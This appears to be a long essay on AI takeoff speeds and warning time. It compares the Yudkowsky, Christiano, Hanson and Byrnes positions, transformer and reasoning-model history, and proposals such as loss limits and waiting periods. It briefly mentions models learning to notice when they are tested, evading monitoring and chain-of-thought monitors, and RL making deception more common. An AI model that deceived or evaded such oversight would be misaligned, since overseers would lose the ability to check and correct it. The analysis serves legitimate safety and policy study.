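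Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system will have precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology must have close to 95 per cent of the effect. For example, he says no digital currency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas carried a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. He also expects the decisive system to be a research prototype somewhat outside the areas that receive most of the money. Companies spent billions on software before AlphaGo, but very few sizeable teams were trying to build a system like it.

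The reactor example shows that thresholds can exist, but not that AI has one. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is better evidence because it concerns intelligence. However, it is a single case, and evolution works very differently from an engineering team.

### Byrnes's case for a brain-like method

Steven Byrnes (2025) makes a more specific version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never become superintelligent, by which he means much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every domain. He expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm like the one in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units and, in his view, starts out knowing almost nothing. The plan for the whole brain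 fits in the genome. With that one design, people have learned to farm, program computers and build rockets, and nobody knows how it works. Byrnes takes this as proof that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

Byrnes guesses that a machine version would need only about one gaming graphics chip to match a person, even for training, and a thousandth of the training compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would take about 2 × 10²². Ten of the illustrative chips could do that in 46 days for about $22,000. He expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to have enough hardware.

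He forecasts such an abrupt jump mainly because he assumes the last stage will take little labour. He thinks it will take a lot of work to get the method to do anything impressive, but that getting from there to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years, spread over two years at most. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years.

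Language models learn useful skills early by imitating human writing, so they can sell well while they still have serious gaps. A brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a grammatical sign language without adults teaching it to them. Byrnes argues that any obstacle to superhuman ability would also stop such a learner from doing useful work that language models can't do. Once it overcame the obstacle, its developers could enlarge it, speed it up and copy it. His case for rapid progress doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He also doubts that the developers would release a product first, since they could afford training without revenue and would do better to spend their time improving the system.

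Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where people could make a lot of money, though his counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize, might have an elegant solution nobody had found. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which also has a $1 million prize. Results like this count against his prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to Google or a programming library, and they make it more likely that AI will help to find the next method. Byrnes had already addressed this possibility by saying that his argument is about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

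He puts the arrival of such a system at 5 to 25 years from 2025, and says that nobody really knows.

### Christiano's weaker versions

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, and the weaker system will already change the world. He predicts that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, which everyone would notice.

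The argument against a sudden jump depends partly on investors. If a company can raise $10 billion to train a system that would dominate the world, somebody could have raised $5 billion six months earlier to train a weaker system that would still transform it, and kept the profits from those six months. By the time anyone can build the more powerful system, others will have found and sold the easy improvements.

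Christiano thinks human evolution is a poor guide to AI progress because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. A trait can change very suddenly if nothing is selecting for it, just as in other technologies, sudden jumps are most common in measures that few engineers work on. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so he expects it to rise fairly smoothly. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

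Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's economic test could fail even if AI improved gradually. A system that designs a vaccine in an hour adds little to output if approval still takes years. This is a fair objection to using economic growth as the measure, but it doesn't refute the claim that weaker versions come first. Other measures, such as what programmers can do with AI, show progress sooner. In 2021 Christiano predicted that coding assistants would get a little less bad each year and would speed up programming a great deal before AI transformed everything. They have developed roughly this way. This supports Christiano's model but isn't strong evidence against Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap would surprise him much.

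### Hanson on lumpy innovation

Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated in 2008 whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world, and later published the debate as a book. Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist hearing a pitch from a company called UberTool. The company plans to improve its own tools in secret, use them to make still better tools, and stop only when it can take over the world. He thought an investor should be very sceptical, because most tools improve through many small advances spread across many firms, and a company that works alone gives up the advances it could have bought or copied.

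He then discussed the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and planned in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Many of the team's ideas are now in every office, but the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else.

The history of AI partly supports Hanson. Training data improved through a long series of modest steps, as he would expect. But in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, progress in model design is very lumpy because the transformer dominates it. Yudkowsky also points out that GPT-3 could do many kinds of task, while Hanson had expected AI to stay specialised. However, Google published the transformer, so many companies benefited from it. A large idea gives one group a lead only if others can't quickly copy it.

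### What it takes to beat a mature method

A new method has to compete with one that thousands of people have spent years improving. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm have made transformers up to ten times as efficient since 2018, and that fitting the software to the chips could have made them another 20 times as efficient as a hasty first version. A new method without either kind of improvement could start up to 200 times less efficient than it could be, and would need to be that much better in principle just to match transformers in its first test.

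Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that if the core algorithm has improved only about tenfold since 2018, it was already fairly close to its limit soon after people adopted it. Much of the later progress came from better data and from getting larger hardware to work, and he thinks a brain-like method would need little of either. He calls this comparison weak evidence. He also expects researchers to make such a method efficient while it still seems irrelevant, because nobody would wait a year for a training run that a few months of programming could shorten.

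Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, is not persuaded that one new idea would cause a sudden jump. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing it took many years of research. He expects people to run an immature version of any new method on an enormous cluster, perhaps combined with language models, and to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

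Another commenter supported him by noting that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should still partly work when some of it is missing. A third disagreed, arguing that engineers developed the steam engine gradually too, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

### The scale at which a new method first works

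Greenblatt's figures for the board game Go help to show how much this disagreement depends on the first version. He estimates that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, gained two to four standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute. On that basis, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expects slower returns when AI reaches the level of top human experts, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The same climb of 5.5 standard deviations would then take

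$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times as much compute. If a new method first matches a skilled person at 2 × 10²² FLOP, as Byrnes expects, 38,000 times as much is about 8 × 10²⁶. The cluster in the earlier table could supply that in three months. If the method first reaches that level at 10²⁷ FLOP, it needs almost 4 × 10³¹, which would take over seven years at 4.1-fold growth, unless the method itself improves. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore expect either a sudden jump or a long climb.

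The number of groups close to the idea also matters. If each rival finds the idea at a rate of 0.2 a year, a single rival takes five years on average to catch up, while the first of fifty takes about five weeks. Many groups working on the same approach would also try, publish and sell more of the weak versions that Christiano expects. But Byrnes's scenario could still happen with many groups close to the idea. He thinks much of the work towards a brain-like method is already public, in little-read papers about small demonstrations. If the missing piece leaked, many groups could complete the method at once, which would shorten the discoverer's lead and make the change more abrupt for everyone else.

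A method can use the overhang only if it runs well on existing chips. A method that needs a new kind of chip or data has to wait until someone designs and manufactures the chips or collects the data. Byrnes expects the method to run well enough on ordinary graphics chips and to learn from little data, so in his scenario neither chips nor data would delay it.

Even a gradual improvement can look sudden to users if a system becomes useful only above a certain level of capability, as might happen with a job that takes many steps and is ruined by a single mistake.

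| Reliability of each step | Success on a 10-step job | Success on a 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On 100-step jobs, the AI goes from useless to fairly dependable, although its success rate on each step rises by less than five percentage points. Christiano's side can point to the middle column and reply that a system failing at long jobs can still make money on short ones. Because the economy contains jobs of every length, the AI becomes dependable for different jobs at different times. This answer is less reassuring if most of the effect comes from one particular ability, such as doing AI research without people.

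### Transformers as a test

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, had been improving machine translation since 2014. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the new model beat the best earlier systems by about two points on a hundred-point scale, after three and a half days of training on eight chips. The result gave specialists good reason to take notice, but it would not have looked revolutionary to anyone else.

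"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in June 2017. OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT, a transformer for analysing text, followed in 2018, and Google put BERT into its search engine in October 2019. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The transformer therefore took about two and a half years to reach a major product and almost five and a half to reach the general public as a chatbot.

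Hardware doesn't fully explain the delay. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, took roughly half as much training compute as GPT-3, by OpenAI's estimates. Somebody could have afforded to train a transformer of nearly GPT-3's size within months of the original transformer paper. But researchers first had to adapt the design from translation to general text, collect enough of that text and write software for larger runs. They also had to convince somebody that a bigger model would be worth the money, and the best-known scaling laws did not appear until 2020.

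The overhang still shortened the time needed to scale up. GPT-3 used about 8,000 times as much compute as the experiments in the transformer paper. At a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, that increase would have taken more than six years, but it took three.

People in the field saw the change as quick, but not as a single jump. When Yudkowsky asked whether transformers made graphs of loss against model size jump around in an interesting way, Christiano answered "not really". He added that transformers had appeared before people began to test models on the tasks where transformers help most. ChatGPT seemed sudden to most of the public, although developers had been able to pay for access to GPT-3 for more than two years.

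### Reasoning models as a test

Reasoning models spread much faster. In January 2022 Google researchers showed that large language models solved more problems if the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. In November 2023 the press reported that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, whose model could solve some school-level math problems. Later reports linked the project to o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months after that, and by the end of February 2025 Google, xAI and Anthropic had reasoning models too.

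o1's improvement over GPT-4o looked more sudden on some tests than on others. On a 2024 mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 74 per cent. On Epoch AI's broader index, o1's lead equalled only about 15 months of progress. On some writing tasks, people didn't prefer the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o.

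| | Transformer | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Early related method | Attention in translation, 2014 | Written-out steps in prompts, January 2022 |
| First paper or reported prototype | June 2017 | November 2023 |
| Wide effect | November 2022 | February 2025 |
| Lead time | 5 years 5 months | 1 year 3 months |
| What it could reuse | Chips and public text | Chips, pretrained models and problems with checkable answers |
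| Who had reason to find it sudden | The public | The public and many researchers outside OpenAI |

Reasoning models probably spread faster because developers could add the new training to models they already had. DeepSeek said that turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, a small fraction of the cost of V3. OpenAI's researchers had at least ten months between the reported prototype and the preview, so they saw a series of improving systems, while outsiders saw one large step. The researchers had even longer if there was an earlier prototype.

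Both cases fit Christiano's account better than Yudkowsky's. Weaker versions came first, well-funded companies did the work, and rivals soon caught up. But these are only two cases, and both ideas worked with the text and chips that companies already used. They don't show what would happen with a method that had no commercial value until it was nearly complete, which is the case Byrnes describes.

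They do suggest a trade-off that makes Byrnes's scenario harder to bring about. An idea that fits into existing systems spreads quickly, but those systems limit its initial advantage. An idea that replaces them could in principle be far better, but its first versions lack years of accumulated improvements. The jump he expects would require a method that replaces nearly everything and is still so efficient that it doesn't need those improvements.

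Larger computing clusters make large jumps in capability easier now than in 2017. The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the largest training run that year used about 4,000 times as much. A team that demonstrated an equally good idea with the same compute today could move it to a cluster capable of 10²⁷ FLOP, 25 million times as much. If the idea's advantage grew with scale as the transformer's did, it would increase about 23-fold with 4,000 times the compute and 650-fold with 25 million times the compute. The next idea of that kind could therefore seem much more sudden than the transformer did, even if it took just as long to develop.

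## How much warning would a new idea leave for alignment research?

If a company can scale up a new idea within a year, alignment researchers may have very little time to react, even if the idea takes decades to appear. *Calendar time* is the number of years until dangerous AI arrives, and *warning time* is how much of that remains once somebody can recognise the danger. A research field can use all of the calendar time to train people and learn about AI in general. But researchers know what kind of system they face only during the warning time, when they can test safeguards on early versions of it.

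Suppose a steady trend will produce a dangerous capability in six years, and after three years anyone can see where the trend is heading. Researchers then have three years of warning. Suppose instead that the capability depends on a new idea, which takes ten years to find on average, and that a company can turn the idea into a working system in ten months. The capability then arrives after almost eleven years on average, but researchers have at most ten months of warning. If the rate of discovery is constant, the chance of finding the idea in the next year is always about 10 per cent, however long the field has already waited.

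A new idea can still leave a long warning if people have to build something before they can use it. The atomic bomb came almost seven years after the discovery of fission, partly because the United States had to build enormous factories first. An AI method that needed a new kind of chip would also leave some warning while manufacturers designed the chip. The warning is shortest when a company can use the idea on chips it already owns and keeps the idea secret.

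### From discovery to release

The timeline below follows a hypothetical idea that does slightly worse than existing methods in small training runs and better in large ones. It assumes that a company already owns the chips for the full run and that the model has a dangerous capability when that run ends. The dates are invented.

| Month | Stage | What the company learns | What outsiders could see |
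|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First test, 10²¹ FLOP | The method works, but not quite as well as the old one | Nothing, unless the team publishes |
| 2 | Scaling test, 10²³ FLOP | The method is now slightly better | Nothing |
| 5 | Scaling test, 10²⁵ FLOP | The advantage grows with scale | Outside evaluators with access to the company could see the result |
| 6 | Full run starts, 10²⁷ FLOP | Whether the gains continue | A regulator would know if the law required notice of large runs |
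| 10 | Run ends and staff start using the model | The dangerous capability has arrived | Evaluators could test the model, and employees might leak the news |
| 14 | Release | How the model performs in public use | Everyone can see the model's abilities |

An evaluator who understands the result in month 5 gets five months of warning, and a regulator who hears about the full run gets four. The public gets none, because it learns about the capability four months after the capability arrives. The inventors get the full ten months only if they guess from a disappointing first test that the method will improve with scale.

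A four-month gap between internal use and release is realistic. Anthropic's loss chart from December 2026 includes three internal models dated August, September and November. The company had released none of them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the chart. The November model scored well above the best public one. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026, but the loss became public only in November, nine months later.

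Leaks can give earlier notice, as they did with OpenAI's Q* project, but a model that could solve some school-level maths problems gave little reason to start emergency preparations.

### Signals and their blind spots

| Signal | Earliest month it could help in the timeline | Ideas it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Never, since the company already has the chips | Any idea that runs on existing chips |
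| Compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 | Ideas that make smaller runs powerful enough |
| Publications | 0, if the team publishes | Secret ideas, and published ones with modest early results |
| Pretraining loss | 2 to 5, if the company shares test results | Ideas used after pretraining, and systems that don't learn by predicting text |
| Capability tests | 10 | Ideas that add abilities nobody tests for |
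| Embedded evaluators | 2 to 5 | Ideas at companies without evaluators, and ideas whose importance the evaluators don't recognise |

Chip purchases show how much a company could train but not what it has learned. When Sutskever's company agreed to buy ten times its previous compute, outsiders could infer that he thought his research was ready to scale, but they couldn't tell what the research was.

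Compute thresholds depend on the link between scale and capability. Caputo warned in early 2025 that planned laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that AI would become more capable through more pretraining. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as in California's 2025 frontier AI law, would miss most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. If methods improve tenfold a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP next year can match one of 10²⁶ today, so legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch the same capability. Thresholds work better for ideas that help little in small runs, because a company then has to cross the threshold to get the benefit.

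Published papers could give the earliest warning, but readers of the transformer paper could not tell from its modest results that the architecture's advantage would grow for years. Laboratories also now publish fewer of their best methods. For both reasons, a lack of exciting papers is weak evidence that nobody has found an important new idea.

A fall in loss can reveal a new idea before a company commits to a full run, but only if the idea improves text prediction during pretraining. A brain-like learner of the kind Byrnes expects might have no comparable loss. The size of the fall can also mislead. In the illustrative scaling law used earlier, a tenfold gain in effective compute lowers a loss of 1.00 by 0.21 but a loss of 0.50 by only 0.10, so someone watching the raw numbers would think the later advance was half as important.

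*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that keeps increasing its spending on compute with one on a fixed budget, when both benefit from better methods and chips. The gap between them eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, but it can last or keep growing on some measures without a limit, such as the length of task an agent can complete. A regulator who tracked only loss or benchmark scores could conclude that the leading company had lost its advantage when it was still pulling ahead in ways that matter.

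Capability tests measure what a finished system can do, whatever method produced it, so they are the best check on ideas such as reasoning training, which barely affect loss. But they give warning late, and testers have to know what to look for. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he did not know which capabilities further progress would bring and that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

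Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could see evidence at every stage. Anthropic set out its plan for them in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. None of these measures would directly show a new method, although a sudden shift of compute to an unfamiliar kind of run would be a clue. Evaluators may also be unable to tell the public what they know, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

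Most of these signals would miss an idea that looks modest at small scale, but evaluators can reduce this risk by asking for results at several scales. In the example of a tilted scaling curve, the new architecture has a loss of 2.64 at 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 2.52 for the old one, so a test at that scale alone would make it look worse. At 10²³ FLOP, the new architecture's loss is 1.52 and the old one's is 1.59. The new architecture's loss has fallen by 42 per cent and the old one's by 37 per cent, and an evaluator who extended both curves would predict a fourfold compute-equivalent gain at 10²⁵ FLOP. Real curves may bend, so extending them would produce false alarms as well as warnings.

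### Pachocki's limit on loss

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to create more time for alignment research. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the passage. The passage's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects today's main ways of checking alignment to become less reliable as loss falls.

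The limit would end when researchers reach a milestone, rather than on a fixed date. This suits research that is hard to schedule, because a fixed delay could run out before anyone had solved the problem. A limit on loss also adjusts automatically to some new ideas. If a better method halves the compute needed for a given loss, the company reaches the limit with half the compute. For this reason, a METR employee, speaking personally in comments quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, thought loss was a much better guide than compute.

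Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's proposal but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily evade the limit by changing the training so that the measured loss got worse while the model remained just as capable. And he worries that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into RL, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, each a set of tasks with a way to score the results, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

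Kaplan proposes to track loss alongside the trained model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, adds that Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan describes his evidence as preliminary and admits that no solid science of alignment exists yet.

The two proposals overlap, since Pachocki also wanted other measurements. Kaplan's additions would detect an idea like reasoning training, but mostly after the model exists. A company can forecast loss before it starts a run. In the timeline, a limit on loss could therefore stop the full run in month 6, while a test of the finished model would have to wait until month 10. If a company used loss to decide whether to start a run and capability tests to decide how to use the model, it would cover more ideas than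 with either measure alone.

Comparing companies' models would still be difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, which lowers their loss per token. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but companies would also have to agree on the test text.

A limit could also make the next jump larger. Lorica notes that companies might use the delay to find better training methods. If methods kept improving tenfold a year during a two-year limit, a company could increase the effective compute of its next run by up to a hundredfold when the limit ended, without buying more chips. The real figure would probably be lower because the company couldn't test its ideas at full scale until then.

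In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest a definition for rules that would restrict research too. They aim to limit the compute that companies use to improve AI while leaving them free to use the rest for safety. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities research. But they treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for steady improvements that require many experiments but less so for new ideas. Under such a rule, a team could still discover an idea that took as little compute to test as the transformer did, and the limit would slow the team down only when it tried to scale the idea up.

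### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve AI.

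Under the "speed limit" proposed by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to allow routine help, such as code for filtering data, but prevent a chain of models from designing their successors without human understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

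These measures would probably add much less time than their lengths suggest. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that 14-day waits would add only 84 days if loss of control were six model generations away and research stopped completely during each wait. Research would actually continue, because staff could keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days and 60-day waits by 126.

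A simple calculation shows why the effect is limited. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did. In a 60-day wait, staff using the older model do the work that the new one would have helped them finish in 40 days:

$$60 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.5}\right) = 20\ \text{days lost}$$

Six such waits delay progress by 120 days. If each model were three times as useful as the last, each wait would delay progress by 40 days instead of 20, so waiting periods slow progress most when each new model greatly speeds up research.

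The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). One likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic will have better methods when it resumes training. Other companies also keep working. But the value of a delay also depends on how people use the time. Amodei said that this one had already helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

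People also disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping on safety research, and would probably require an agreement with China. Both are far longer than the time a 60-day wait would provide in Gould and Bostock's model.

A waiting period also covers only one way a new idea could become dangerous. It would slow a company whose latest model had become very good at inventing training methods, but not one whose staff found the idea themselves or with an older model. In the timeline, the wait would begin in month 10, after the dangerous capability had arrived. Staff would have time to study the new system before using it to design the next one, but no extra time to prepare for the new system itself.

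### Would today's alignment work carry over?

If a new idea leaves little warning, researchers will depend mostly on alignment methods that already exist. In 2016, Christiano argued for working on *prosaic* AI alignment, which assumes that developers will build very powerful systems with roughly the methods they already use. If so, those systems could arrive fairly soon, which makes the problem urgent. Researchers can also work on it now, because they can run experiments on real systems instead of guessing about unknown ones.

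Some of that work has survived a change of architecture. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. The networks were small and weren't language models. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT. The method carried over because it needs only behaviour that people can compare, whatever kind of network produces it.

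Other methods depend much more on how current systems work. A chain-of-thought monitor is useful only while models reason in readable text. Tools for interpreting a transformer's internal calculations might need rebuilding for a different architecture. Safety tests that assume the released model will behave like the tested one would be less reliable if the model kept learning after release. Researchers should take that possibility seriously, since Sutskever and Kokotajlo both think learning from experience is among the things current AI lacks.

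These cases are the main argument for more general theory. A result about how goals form in any learning system would still apply after a change of method, and researchers could work on it without knowing what the new method will be. But they would get little feedback. A theory may rest on assumptions that the eventual system doesn't satisfy, and nobody could find out until the system existed.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in RL make a trait, such as a tendency to deceive, more common as training continues, and tests it on several kinds of RL training. The framework should be more general than a fix for one model's bad habits, and it might apply to new architectures that still learn from rewards. It would be less useful for a system that acquired its goals in another way.

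Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how far alignment training generalises. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although the training hadn't covered such cases directly. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits.

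Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging in December, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training often fails to carry over between situations within the same model, researchers shouldn't assume that a method will carry over to a new kind of learner. Kutasov's results suggest that explaining why a principle matters has a better chance of carrying over than correcting particular failures. Explanations might help any system that learns from text, while corrections are probably specific to the model that made those mistakes.

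Even an alignment method that carries over perfectly may not be good enough for a more capable system. Fogelson and colleagues point out that expected harm depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how much damage it can do each time. They express it as

$$H = \varepsilon\, r^{t}$$

where ε is the rate of misbehaviour, r is the factor by which the damage per incident grows each year, and t is the number of years. If the damage triples in a year while researchers halve the rate of misbehaviour, expected harm still rises by half. If a new idea raised the potential damage tenfold in a few months, researchers would need to cut the rate tenfold in the same time just to keep the risk where it was.

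### Preparing for a long wait and short notice

The best preparation depends on whether people expect steady progress or a long wait that ends abruptly.

| | Steady trend | Long wait with short notice |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Test safeguards on each new model and improve them for the next | Find methods that work on many kinds of learning system |
| Tests | Follow known abilities and extend their trends | Compare new methods at several sizes, and look for unfamiliar abilities |
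| Rules | Tighten requirements as capabilities rise | Give an agency the power to delay a run before anyone needs it |
| People and compute | Expand as the systems improve | Keep a team and some chips ready to switch to a new method within weeks |
| Main danger | Safeguards fit current systems too closely | Skills, funding and political support fade during the wait |

Some preparations help in both cases. Better security protects models built with new or old methods, and embedded evaluators can track a steady trend while looking for anything unexpected. General theory is most valuable if the wait is long, because it takes years to develop and could save time at the end. If current models turn out to be enough, or if they find their replacements and help align them, detailed work on current models is most valuable.

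A short delay also helps more if researchers have prepared. Suppose a group starting from nothing needs 24 months to develop safeguards for a new kind of system, while a group that can build on earlier work needs eight. With three years of warning, both groups finish in time. With the five months an evaluator has in the illustrative timeline, the unprepared group finishes 19 months late and the prepared group three months late. If a regulator could pause the training run for 90 days, the prepared group would finish in time, but the unprepared group would still be 16 months late.

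Governments do not yet have the tools for such a pause across several companies and countries. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in a signed statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop them. Sutskever added a comment urging people to build the tools before they need them. Preparing early matters especially if he is right that progress depends on a missing idea, because five months would be very little time to negotiate an international agreement.
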